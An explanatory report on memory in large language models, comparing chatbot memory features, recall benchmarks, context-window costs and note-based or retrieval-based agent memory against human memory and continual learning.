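# Is AI's Weak Memory a Temporary Engineering Gap or a Barrier to Human-Level Intelligence?

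## The competing claims and how language models remember

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Such models run chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company trains a model on an enormous body of text and practice tasks and then releases it. After that, what users type normally doesn't change the model. Even so, ChatGPT can take account of a returning user's job, diet and travel plans from last month when it answers her. Researchers and company heads disagree about what kind of ability this is, how much it will improve, and whether machines need it to become as intelligent as people.

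### Three positions and three questions

People who expect ordinary engineering to close the gap with human memory can point to ChatGPT's progress. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT first gained a memory in April 2024. It saved facts mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as the word "remember", and these notes became outdated. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles what looks useful. The company concedes that this version was never sufficient on its own, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a more capable one. On this view, memory is a product feature that improves with each release. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that several kinds of add-on memory already existed and that adapting them for autonomous learning needed no breakthrough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,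 goes furthest. Kantrowitz, in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (2025), quotes him as saying that no human assistant can remember every word a person has ever said, and that AI "is definitely gonna be able to do that".

One can accept all of this and still deny that it is the kind of memory that matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show and concluded that the models' fundamental problem is that they don't improve over time as a person does. He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched the instrument, each of whom tries to play, fails, and leaves written notes for the next. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel argues that no notes could let the last student play well at the first attempt. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026)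 makes the same objection in its title. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning (becoming more competent through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities), told Transformer for *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. Nobody had demonstrated this when the article appeared in January 2026.

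A third position makes the dispute largely irrelevant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that broad training already gives a model far wider knowledge than any person has, and that it can learn the rest from material supplied during the job. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens (words or parts of words). Amodei said the two together "may just be enough", but he did not claim to know, and Anthropic was also working on lasting learning.

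Much of the confusion about AI's weak memory comes from treating three questions as one: what is missing today, how hard it is to add, and whether human-level intelligence needs it. Someone can consistently hold that a great deal is missing, that adding it will take decades, and that human-level intelligence hardly depends on it.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about what models lack, but they disagree about how hard it will be to fix. Amodei describes what models do within a session as like human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He told Patel there was a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two, while Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and naturally as a person does. So even Patel, the best-known spokesman for the barrier view, forecasts only a fairly short delay. Ryan Greenblatt,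 an AI safety researcher who replied beneath Patel's essay, thinks the shortfall is one of degree, in that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and have lower sample efficiency, meaning that they need more experience to reach a given level of skill.

Loose terms confuse the last question most. Patel is thinking of whole jobs, while Amodei is thinking of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" and the trillions of dollars it would earn. A system could earn that much and still be unable to learn what an apprentice learns. In this report, human-level intelligence means matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, which is close to how Dan Hendrycks and co-authors define artificial general intelligence.

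### Where a new fact can go

Suppose a manager tells a new employee that a client wants its invoices in euros. The employee writes an invoice in euros that afternoon and another a month later without a reminder. Now suppose the manager tells a language model instead.

The knowledge a model brings to the job is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network influences the others. The weights start out random, and during training the computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to them until the network's output improves. They come to hold general knowledge of invoices and currencies, but not the client's preference, which appeared in no training text. During use, the computer runs new text through the weights without changing them. Transformer points out that even telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on them.

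*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory in brains and language models, lists three places where new information can go: the context window, an external store, or the model itself, through further training or direct editing.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. While the manager's sentence remains in it, the invoices come out in euros. Even if she never states the rule but corrects two invoices from dollars to euros, the third will probably be in euros. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using examples or feedback in the context window, with no change to the weights. Patel saw it when he wrote essays with a model. The first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself, the next ones were good. The improvement was lost when the session ended. Similarly,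 when the manager opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the window is empty, so the client gets an invoice in dollars.

External memory is the usual fix. Software around the model saves a note ("invoice this client in euros") in a file or database and places it in Tuesday's context. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The software must record the preference and find the note when an invoice comes up, and the model must then act on it. If the invoice is in dollars, it doesn't show which step failed. OpenAI's help page warns that ChatGPT's memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". Notes also tend to keep a decision but lose the reason for it. Patel reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would undo an optimization he had worked out with it, because the session summary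 left out the explanation.

The remaining option is a weight update, which uses new experience to make a lasting change to the model's weights or to a small set of added weights. A developer could train the model further on this client's past invoices, after which it would write euros without a note in the context window. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new material. Ordinary use of most released systems does not trigger such an update. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google researchers published a "sleep" method on October 27, 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves recent information into its long-term weights. Google has not announced a product that uses the method.

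Sources disagree about whether a saved note counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and by that definition today's chatbots do not learn once released. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls that an assumption left over from the field's early years. It also counts ability that builds up outside the model, in stored memories, libraries of reusable skills and rules for interaction. The choice of definition partly determines what seems to be missing, before any evidence is examined. It seems better to leave the mechanism open and ask what the whole system can do after an experience that it could not do before.

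### Human memory as a yardstick

Both camps borrow from psychology, which distinguishes several kinds of memory. The employee uses all of them to handle the euro rule, and researchers have proposed a counterpart to each in language models.

| Kind of memory | In the employee | Usual counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Working: what one has in mind right now | Keeps the manager's words in mind while filling in the form | The context window |
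| Episodic: particular events | Recalls Monday's conversation and who was there | A dated log of past chats that the software can search |
| Semantic: facts, apart from how one learned them | Knows that this client pays in euros | Saved notes, or general knowledge in the weights |
| Procedural: how to do things | Sets the currency without thinking about it | The weights, or stored code and instructions |

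People constantly move material between these stores, but it is hard to design a machine that can tell when a set of episodes should become a rule. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a customer-service system that has handled hundreds of similar complaints and might condense them into one rule, that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. An employee who has heard the euro request from three German clients will probably ask the fourth before sending anything, but a system that only files each request under the client's name will not.

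The counterparts in the table are only approximate. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which sets out the scheme for agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions), treats the weights as a form of procedural memory, while *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) treats them as semantic memory. Either label is defensible, since the same weights carry both facts and know-how. The kinds of human memory are not cleanly separated either. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that research on consolidation, the movement of recent learning from a temporary store into a lasting one, suggests that the human systems interact and that memories gradually change from one kind into another.

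The most influential comparison concerns learning speed. A network that learns by small changes to its weights generalizes well. The tradeoff, as *A complementary systems account of word learning* explains, is that it can take in new material only slowly, over many presentations, and only if the trainer mixes the new examples with old ones. An abrupt switch to new material wipes out the old. Yet people can learn a fact from one sentence. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed an explanation called complementary learning systems theory, in which the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records each episode at once, in patterns of activity that overlap little, so that new memories do not overwrite older ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses overlapping patterns and slowly extracts what many episodes have in common.

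The hippocampus then replays what it has stored, often during sleep, which gives the neocortex the gradual, mixed practice it needs. Physical evidence supports the basic parts of this account. *From Observation to Intervention* cites recordings in which human neurons, in the region that includes the hippocampus, begin to respond to a new pairing of person and place after very few exposures. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes recordings from animals in which hippocampal cells repeat their earlier activity at higher speed during rest. The employee first remembers Monday's conversation as an episode. A year later she knows about the euros, but may have forgotten who told her.

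*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) maps this onto language models, with in-context learning as the hippocampus and further training as consolidation. The comparison fits well in that the context window takes in a new fact immediately and exactly, while the weights change slowly and hold general knowledge. But the hippocampus keeps Monday's episode after the conversation is over, and a context window does not. External memory can keep the episode, but it is never consolidated into the weights, so the model reads the note about euros for the hundredth invoice just as it did for the first. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same pattern across current designs. Nearly all adaptation happens in the external store while the core model stays fixed, so the store either grows without limit or loses details that may matter. They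 propose occasional updates that distil the store into the weights.

Other differences favour the machine, or neither side clearly. A context window can hold a million tokens word for word, far beyond any person's working memory. An employee's brain works for one employer, but a single set of weights may serve millions of customers, most of whom should never learn how this client likes to pay. The theory of the brain is also a simplification. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites work showing that people can pick up general structure within minutes, and that the hippocampus, supposedly the specialist in single episodes, takes part. Whether a system resembles the brain, for example by having a component called a "hippocampus", is therefore weak evidence about how well it can learn.

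### Five checks on any claim of memory

The remaining option is to test behaviour. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. These criteria correspond roughly to the first three checks below. The dispute over human-like learning depends on the last two.

1. Is the information kept? The manager mentions the euros, starts a new conversation some days later and asks which currency the client prefers.

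2. Does the system use it unprompted? This time she just asks for an invoice. OpenAI's example is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas without mentioning her diet. A system can answer the direct question correctly and still fail here, because nothing in the request points to the stored fact.

3. Does the system revise it when the world changes? The client switches to Swiss francs in June. Such a change, which makes part of what a system learned out of date, is called drift. The next invoice should be in francs, and the system should still be able to explain why the one from March was in euros.

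4. Does it improve later work? This takes a comparison with a stateless baseline, the same system on the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. The gain is the score with accumulated experience minus the score of that baseline. If fifty corrected invoices make the fifty-first better, and for a client the system has never dealt with, then it has learned something about invoicing. Perfect recall of fifty preferences would not show that.

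5. At what cost? The bill can include computing time, privacy, and older abilities that an update damages. Longer contexts take up more memory on expensive chips, as Amodei explained to Patel. Personal weights could cost more still, because a company runs a large model cheaply only by serving many requests from the same weights at once. By Patel's rough estimate the efficient number is above 2,400 for one well-known model. If learning on the job required a full private set of weights, he reckons, a person using them alone might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work.

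## Testing what a chatbot's memory feature retains

The first three checks are whether a system keeps information, uses it unprompted and revises it when the world changes. They are easiest to apply to chatbots with a memory feature, because anyone with an account can try them. ChatGPT is the natural one to start with because OpenAI has scored three generations of its memory.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

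ChatGPT's saved memories of April 2024 were a list of short notes that it wrote during a conversation and stored separately from the chat. OpenAI's launch examples include a kindergarten teacher with 25 students who prefers 50-minute lessons. A note like that can stay true for years, but the system did not go back and correct notes that became outdated. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of two conflicting notes, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

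In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which can pick up something the user mentioned only in passing or combine remarks from several chats. At first it ran alongside the list of notes. The version that OpenAI began releasing on June 4, 2026 replaces the list, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain how to switch back. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this version writes a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

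Dreaming also edits the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Without that edit, a user back home in California who wants takeaway gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

OpenAI calls the product of dreaming a "memory state" and says it is meant to give each conversation fresh, relevant context. That makes it a form of external memory, which the model reads along with the user's question. OpenAI's description doesn't mention any weight update, although it says dreaming allows ChatGPT "to learn from many conversations".

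A user's chats can also affect the model's weights through training. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a particular setting on. This training changes a model that everybody shares, and it isn't how ChatGPT recalls one user's travel plans.

Besides the profile, the help page says ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes. ChatGPT searches the chat history only when doing so is "likely to improve a response", and OpenAI gives no detail on how the system decides this. The system seems likely to miss some relevant remarks. For example, a request for a cake recipe contains no hint that the user mentioned a broken oven three weeks earlier.

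Users can't determine everything ChatGPT remembers by inspection either. A summary page shows the highlights of the profile, and a list of sources under an answer can show which chat or file contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that both may leave things out. *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied, points out that automatic editing adds another risk. Entries in the old list went wrong because they weren't updated, whereas Dreaming can rewrite a correct memory into a wrong one, and the user may never see the change. Users can find out only by asking ChatGPT questions and looking at what it does.

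### Claude and Gemini

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude built its memory by summarizing conversations after they ended. Now it adds to memory during a conversation, as Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) reported. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the next conversation starts from the new date. The user can also tell Claude to remember something.

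Each Claude project has its own memory, so a fact from one project should not turn up in another. Claude also leaves sensitive topics out of memory unless the user turns on a setting for them. Even with that setting on, it does not store government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. A privacy rule may therefore explain why a fact is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the memory feature does not include Claude Code, the programming tool whose lost notes Patel complained about.

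According to a June 2026 account by Digital Applied, Google's Gemini also works from a profile. A model summarises past chats into the profile, the software adds recent messages to it, and Gemini can also use Gmail and Google Drive if the user allows it. The three products differ in what they store and when they write it, but by these accounts all three rely on external memory.

### OpenAI's own scores

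OpenAI tested its three systems on the three things it wants from memory and published the results as charts. The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* report the same numbers where their coverage overlaps.

| Measure | 2024: saved notes | 2025: notes plus early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
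| Staying current | no figure in either report | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The often-quoted rise in following preferences, from 31.4% to 71.3%, took two years, while the rise in staying current, from 52.2% to 75.1%, took one. In that same year, 2025 to 2026, staying current improved by 22.9 points, compared with 16 for following preferences and 14.9 for recalling facts. So the June update helped most with stale memories, one of the problems OpenAI says it built the system to solve.

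OpenAI tests recall with requests that ChatGPT can answer well only if it has a fact about the user. In its example, a diver asks what she needs to buy to get automatic flash exposure with her underwater camera setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping checklist. With memory, it names her camera, housing and two kinds of flash, recommends a trigger for one of them, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both. Memory supplied only the list of equipment, while the advice came from web pages about compatibility and the model's reasoning about them.

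The scores are good evidence of steady improvement in personal recall. ChatGPT went from missing most of the facts to missing about one in six, and such a large improvement on all the measures is unlikely to result only from how OpenAI chose its questions. It still failed to follow preferences more than a quarter of the time, so in June it did not have the perfect memory that Altman promises.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the memory system. Digital Applied points out that OpenAI did not publish its questions or its method. OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's underlying models several times over the same two years, and a stronger model may make better use of the same notes.

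OpenAI also reports no score for people. A human assistant who had read all of a client's messages might recall more than 82.8% of the facts or much less, so the figure can't show how close ChatGPT is to human memory. None of the three measures covers improvement in skill, which requires a different test. The diver gets a better answer because ChatGPT has her equipment list, but it would be no better at advising the next diver.

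### How recall benchmarks work

Researchers outside the companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Maharana and colleagues introduced one of the most widely used, LoCoMo, in 2024. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), they gave each of two language models a personality and a timeline of life events, had them chat over many sessions, and asked people to correct the inconsistencies. Single-hop questions can be answered from one passage ("What breed is Maria's dog?"), while multi-hop questions require combining several. Others depend on dates or general knowledge, and adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation.

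*LongMemEval* (2024) is closer to how people use a chatbot. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. The questions test five abilities: finding a fact, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact that has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. In the commonly used version, each history is about 115,000 tokens long. *AMA* (2026) compares the design to looking for a needle in a haystack.

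A system can score well on such questions by search alone. Suppose Maria says in one session that she has adopted a greyhound. The software splits the conversation into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It only has to store these until someone asks about her dog. It then converts the question into numbers too, finds the chunks with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model, which copies out the word "greyhound".

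LoCoMo makes the search especially easy because its conversations are short, averaging about 16,600 tokens by *AMA*'s count. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) includes among its comparisons a plain search program that uses chunks of 4,096 tokens, which divides an average conversation into four or five chunks. Another comparison skips the search and gives the model the entire dialogue. A million-token context window could hold about sixty average LoCoMo conversations, or eight LongMemEval histories of 115,000 tokens each.

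When LongMemEval came out, doing well on it required more than this. The commercial chatbots and long-context models of 2024 did substantially worse when they had to rely on a long history. Better search helped, specifically storing sessions in smaller pieces, adding extracted facts to the index, and using dates in the question to narrow the results. These improvements support the view that ordinary engineering can fix forgetfulness, though they leave the model itself unchanged.

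Published scores on both benchmarks are hard to compare for several reasons, the first being that researchers often drop the adversarial questions. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) use the customary 1,540, which exclude the 446 adversarial ones. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) also excludes them, on the grounds that most competing systems don't support them and that they mainly test whether a system can detect an unanswerable question. That is a fair reason in a study of retrieval, but the resulting scores don't penalize a chatbot that makes up an answer whenever it finds nothing. Of the remaining 1,540 questions, 841 are single-hop.

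Researchers describe the benchmark inconsistently. *AMA* reports 10 conversations, while *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) reports 50 shorter ones, averaging about 9,200 tokens. A total of 1,986 questions, at roughly 200 per conversation, is consistent with 10 conversations.

Grading also differs. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, a second language model marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct one. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* uses a similar method with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and runs the grading three times because the marks can vary. A more lenient grader would raise every score without any change in memory. *Memanto* (2026) warns that as context windows grow, scores depend increasingly on the underlying model's reasoning and less on the design of its memory. A LoCoMo percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions, grader and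 model were used.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests a harder ability, acting in line with something the user said earlier when the new request doesn't mention it. The study lengthened the dialogues for 100 cases of each of three kinds of memory. As the dialogues grew, recall of simple, localized facts held up, recall of events scattered through the dialogue declined steadily, and the ability to respect earlier constraints collapsed. This is probably the best evidence here that a good score for looking things up does little to predict whether a system will use what it has stored. It also fits OpenAI's own results, in which following preferences got the lowest of the three scores in 2026.

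### A two-week test at home

A user can test for these failures by telling the chatbot ten facts and asking about them later. The facts should be harmless, true, new to the chatbot and hard to guess, for example that her oven is broken and she can cook only on the stovetop. Before starting, she writes down each fact, the question she will ask about it and the answers she will accept, because it is tempting to grade the answers generously afterwards.

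1. Days 1 to 3: mention the facts in ordinary chats while asking about something else. For half of them, add "remember this", to see whether the cue makes a difference.

2. Days 5 to 7: open new sessions and ask indirectly. "Suggest a birthday cake" should produce one that needs no oven. The gap of a day or more is there because memory updates can take time to go through.

3. Day 8: change three of the facts, again in passing. The new oven has arrived.

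4. Days 10 to 12: ask about the changed facts, both indirectly ("What should I cook on Sunday?") and directly ("Does my oven work?"). Then ask what was true before.

5. Day 13: ask about five things she never said, some of them close to things she did say. "What colour did I say the new oven was?" is a good one, because the chatbot has a record of the oven and none of its colour.

6. Day 14: make five requests that the facts should not affect, such as a recipe for a friend's kitchen.

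The questions can spoil the test, because a chat about cakes and ovens becomes part of the history that the memory system reads. Since August 27, 2026, temporary chats in ChatGPT have been able to use existing memories without creating or updating any, if the user chooses the personalized option at the start. She should plant and change the facts in regular chats, outside any project with its own separate memory, and ask the test questions in personalized temporary chats. On a chatbot without such a mode, it is safer to use each fact for only one question.

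An unpersonalized temporary chat uses no memory, so she can use it as a baseline. If it also suggests a no-bake cheesecake, the success in the other chat may have been luck.

There are five failures to look for, and the oven can produce all of them.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | ChatGPT suggests a sponge cake while the oven is still broken |
| Staleness | It goes on avoiding the oven after the new one has arrived |
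| Contradiction | It confirms in one chat that the oven works and plans around a broken one in the next |
| Invention | It gives the new oven a colour |
| Misplaced use | It rules out baking in the friend's kitchen |

LongMemEval has questions that would reveal when a chatbot omits a fact, relies on an outdated one or makes one up. None of the five abilities it tests covers using a remembered fact where it doesn't belong, and a system tuned only to bring up more facts could easily do this more often.

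When ChatGPT fails an indirect question, she can ask the same thing directly. If "Does my oven work?" gets the right answer, ChatGPT had access to the fact but failed to apply it. If it doesn't, she can check the summary page next, although a fact missing from the summary may still be in memory. The list of sources under an answer can help her identify outdated information, since it sometimes shows that ChatGPT relied on an old chat. She will usually need to ask two differently worded questions in separate sessions to find a contradiction.

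Ten facts are enough to find these failures but too few to measure how common they are. If ChatGPT gets eight out of ten right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94% (the 95% confidence interval). OpenAI's recall scores for 2025 and 2026 both fall inside that range, so a home test this small could not distinguish the two systems.

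## Storing experience in context, notes and databases

A chatbot can remember a broken oven with one line of text, but six months in a job leave a person with thousands of conversations, the reasons behind decisions, and habits she may never have put into words. Developers have five main ways to carry this kind of experience forward without changing the model's weights. They can keep the full record in the context window, have the model summarize it, let the model keep a file of notes, store entries in a searchable database, or have the model build a playbook of lessons.

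### Keeping the whole record in context

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 250 words a minute, roughly a normal reading speed, the employee would take in 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens.

Each of those tokens takes up memory for as long as it stays in the window. In a standard design, every layer of the network computes a key for each token, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. To produce the next token, each layer compares a query, computed from the latest token, with the keys of all the earlier tokens and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. The computer stores the keys and values in a key-value cache in fast memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

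Take an illustrative model with 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or about 6.5 terabytes for 20 million tokens. If the model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the record of one person's half-year would fill nearly fifty times as much memory as the model itself. Computing time grows even faster, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. A text twenty times as long needs 400 times as many comparisons. As for price, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens. At that rate a single reading of 20 million tokens would cost $200,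 if the model could take in so much.

Engineers have several ways to reduce the memory and computation that a long context requires. Compression merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens or stores the numbers less precisely. With sparse attention, the model uses only a limited number of promising entries. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size, but the model may then be unable to recover an exact figure from the second month.

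The savings are large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese company's million-token model, describes a combination of compression, sparse attention and low-precision numbers. At a million tokens, its cache takes about 2% of the space of a conventional cache with the same heads, dimension and number size as the example above. At that ratio, the 80-layer model would need 6.6 gigabytes instead of 328. If the same ratio held at 20 million tokens, six months of work would need about 131 gigabytes, which is expensive for one user but not absurdly so. DeepSeek continued this work in September with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), whose subtitle refers to pushing the limits of cache compression. The amount of memory needed is therefore a poor reason to expect a permanent barrier.

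Context windows are still too short. At the rate assumed here, a million tokens cover about 50 hours of work, a little over a working week. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks", but that describes the length of the task, and an agent can use summaries and notes to get through a task longer than its window.

Models also use information in the middle of a long window less reliably than information near either end, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks. Researchers call the decline in long contexts "context rot", and it isn't clear how severe it is in current models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, padded prompts to about 790,000 tokens and found that accuracy changed by fewer than four points. But padding is an easy case because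 it isn't easily mistaken for the relevant text, whereas six months of real work would include superseded instructions and near-duplicates of every task. Even so, keeping the whole record works well when it fits in the window. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), it did better than every more elaborate memory system tested.

### Summaries

When a session nears the limit of the context window, the software can have the model summarize the session so far, then remove the older text and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the job lasts long enough, the model will eventually summarize its own summary.

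When a model summarizes its context, it has to predict which details will matter later. *The Horizon Gap* describes research in which generic summaries dropped details that a later step needed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, cite a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped instructions about how the agent should behave. The user then sees the assistant follow a rule at first and later break it.

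The details that survive can also change meaning. Suppose a client is considering a switch to Swiss francs in June. After one rewrite, the summary says the client will switch in June. After another, it says the client pays in francs, so the March invoice goes out in the wrong currency. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured such errors by following stored notes through repeated rewriting. With Google's Gemma model, 8.4% of notes had the wrong timing at first, and 69.7% did by the fourth round. Mistakes about whether something was planned, uncertain or already done rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Alibaba's Qwen, both rates ended above 90%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

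### A file of notes

An agent can also write notes to a file while it works and read them at the start of the next session. Unlike a summary, the notes can be selective from the beginning. A person can open the file and correct it, but the agent loses whatever it didn't write down.

The clearest evidence that notes can carry skills comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a coding assistant control a simulated body on a small island. Thirteen agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there without an assigned goal. Every hour the software cleared each agent's context and restored the island, so only the agent's files carried over. The researchers then gave each agent four tasks and compared it with agents whose memory files were empty, effectively a stateless baseline.

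The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 built more than two five-block towers, but only two newcomers did. The island starts with 12 blocks, so building a third tower requires knowing that throwing a rock hard produces more. Six agents also found that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the designers didn't know their simulator allowed. Experience made little difference on one task, building the tallest single tower.

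Cloos and colleagues then erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* calls this the "frozen novice" problem: such an agent's competence without its notes never changes, however much it records. The experiment supports this claim. But the agents had the skill as long as the software supplied the notes, and that would be enough for many jobs.

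Mistakes saved in a file last as long as skills do. One agent recorded that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders, and its towers became significantly taller after the researchers deleted the note. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never got onto one in its 30 hours or in the tests.

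Stronger models seem to get more out of a notes file. Anthropic had Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game in which every attempt starts from the beginning, so lessons from earlier defeats are valuable. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no absolute scores or number of games in its announcement, so the larger improvement could be 30 points instead of 10, or 3 instead of 1. Fable 5 might also reach the final act more often because it is better at the game, with or without notes.

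### Retrieval from a database

A notes file that the agent reads from start to finish eventually becomes too long. A database can hold far more, because the software fetches only the few entries that seem relevant.

Tablan and colleagues tested a database of this kind, called Spark, on simulated customer service for a bank. After each conversation, the agent writes a short rule (when a customer asks for this, do that) and the question a future agent would ask when it needs the rule. The software stores both. In later conversations, the agent decides when to search, and the database returns the closest matches.

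The researchers gave an agent 97 tasks, with another model playing the customer. A task counted as solved if the bank's records ended up exactly right. The agent went through the whole set four times, finishing each round before starting the next. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between rounds. A second agent also had Spark and learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded. A third had Spark and received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

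| Model | No memory | Told only pass or fail | Given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. The rules also helped models that had not written them. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the tasks with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, more than it solved with its own.

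These results show that a system with fixed weights can benefit from the ordinary feedback of a job, but they show much less about whether it becomes more skilled. The agents met the same 97 tasks in every round, though the customer's wording varied. By the end of the first round, the database held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents with memory did about as well in that round as the agents without it. A lesson helped when the same task came back but did little for a new one. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on a separate rule. That may be true, but it leaves untested whether lessons transfer to new work.

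Storing the right rule evidently wasn't enough, because scores also stayed low for an agent that had received the answers. In the fourth round, after the agent had received a correction for every earlier failure, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 48.

All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark. They have released the test software and the data, so outsiders can check the work. They ran each condition only once, and the feedback in their tests was always correct, whereas a real bank's would sometimes be wrong.

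Retrieval gets harder when the history is longer or the answer depends on several entries. In *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a system that fetched entries by matching words answered 89% of simple questions correctly with a history of about 6,000 tokens, 68% at 32,000 and none at 262,000. On questions that required combining facts, it got only 4% right even with the shortest history. Better search would raise these scores, but as with the invoice in dollars, a wrong answer doesn't show that the search failed.

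### A playbook of lessons

Agentic context engineering, or ACE, aims to keep general lessons instead of a record of events. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes its three roles, all of which language models play:

1. A Generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context.
2. A Reflector reads the record of the attempt and the feedback, and works out what helped or hurt.
3. A Curator adds new lessons to the playbook.

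The Reflector also tags existing lessons as helpful or harmful. *RAMPART* (2026) describes two faults of repeated summarizing that ACE was designed to avoid. The first is brevity bias, in which summaries lose specialized detail because the model tends to write concisely. The second is context collapse, in which a model rewrites the whole text at once and loses information it had accumulated. ACE therefore adds small entries and leaves the old ones in place.

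*SpecForge* (2026) reports a case in which a complete rewrite did temporary damage. An ACE system was writing descriptions of how software behaves, and it rewrote all of them whenever the playbook changed. One rewrite spoiled descriptions that had been correct, which cut the system's score from 0.670 to 0.604. By the next measurement, the score had recovered to 0.689.

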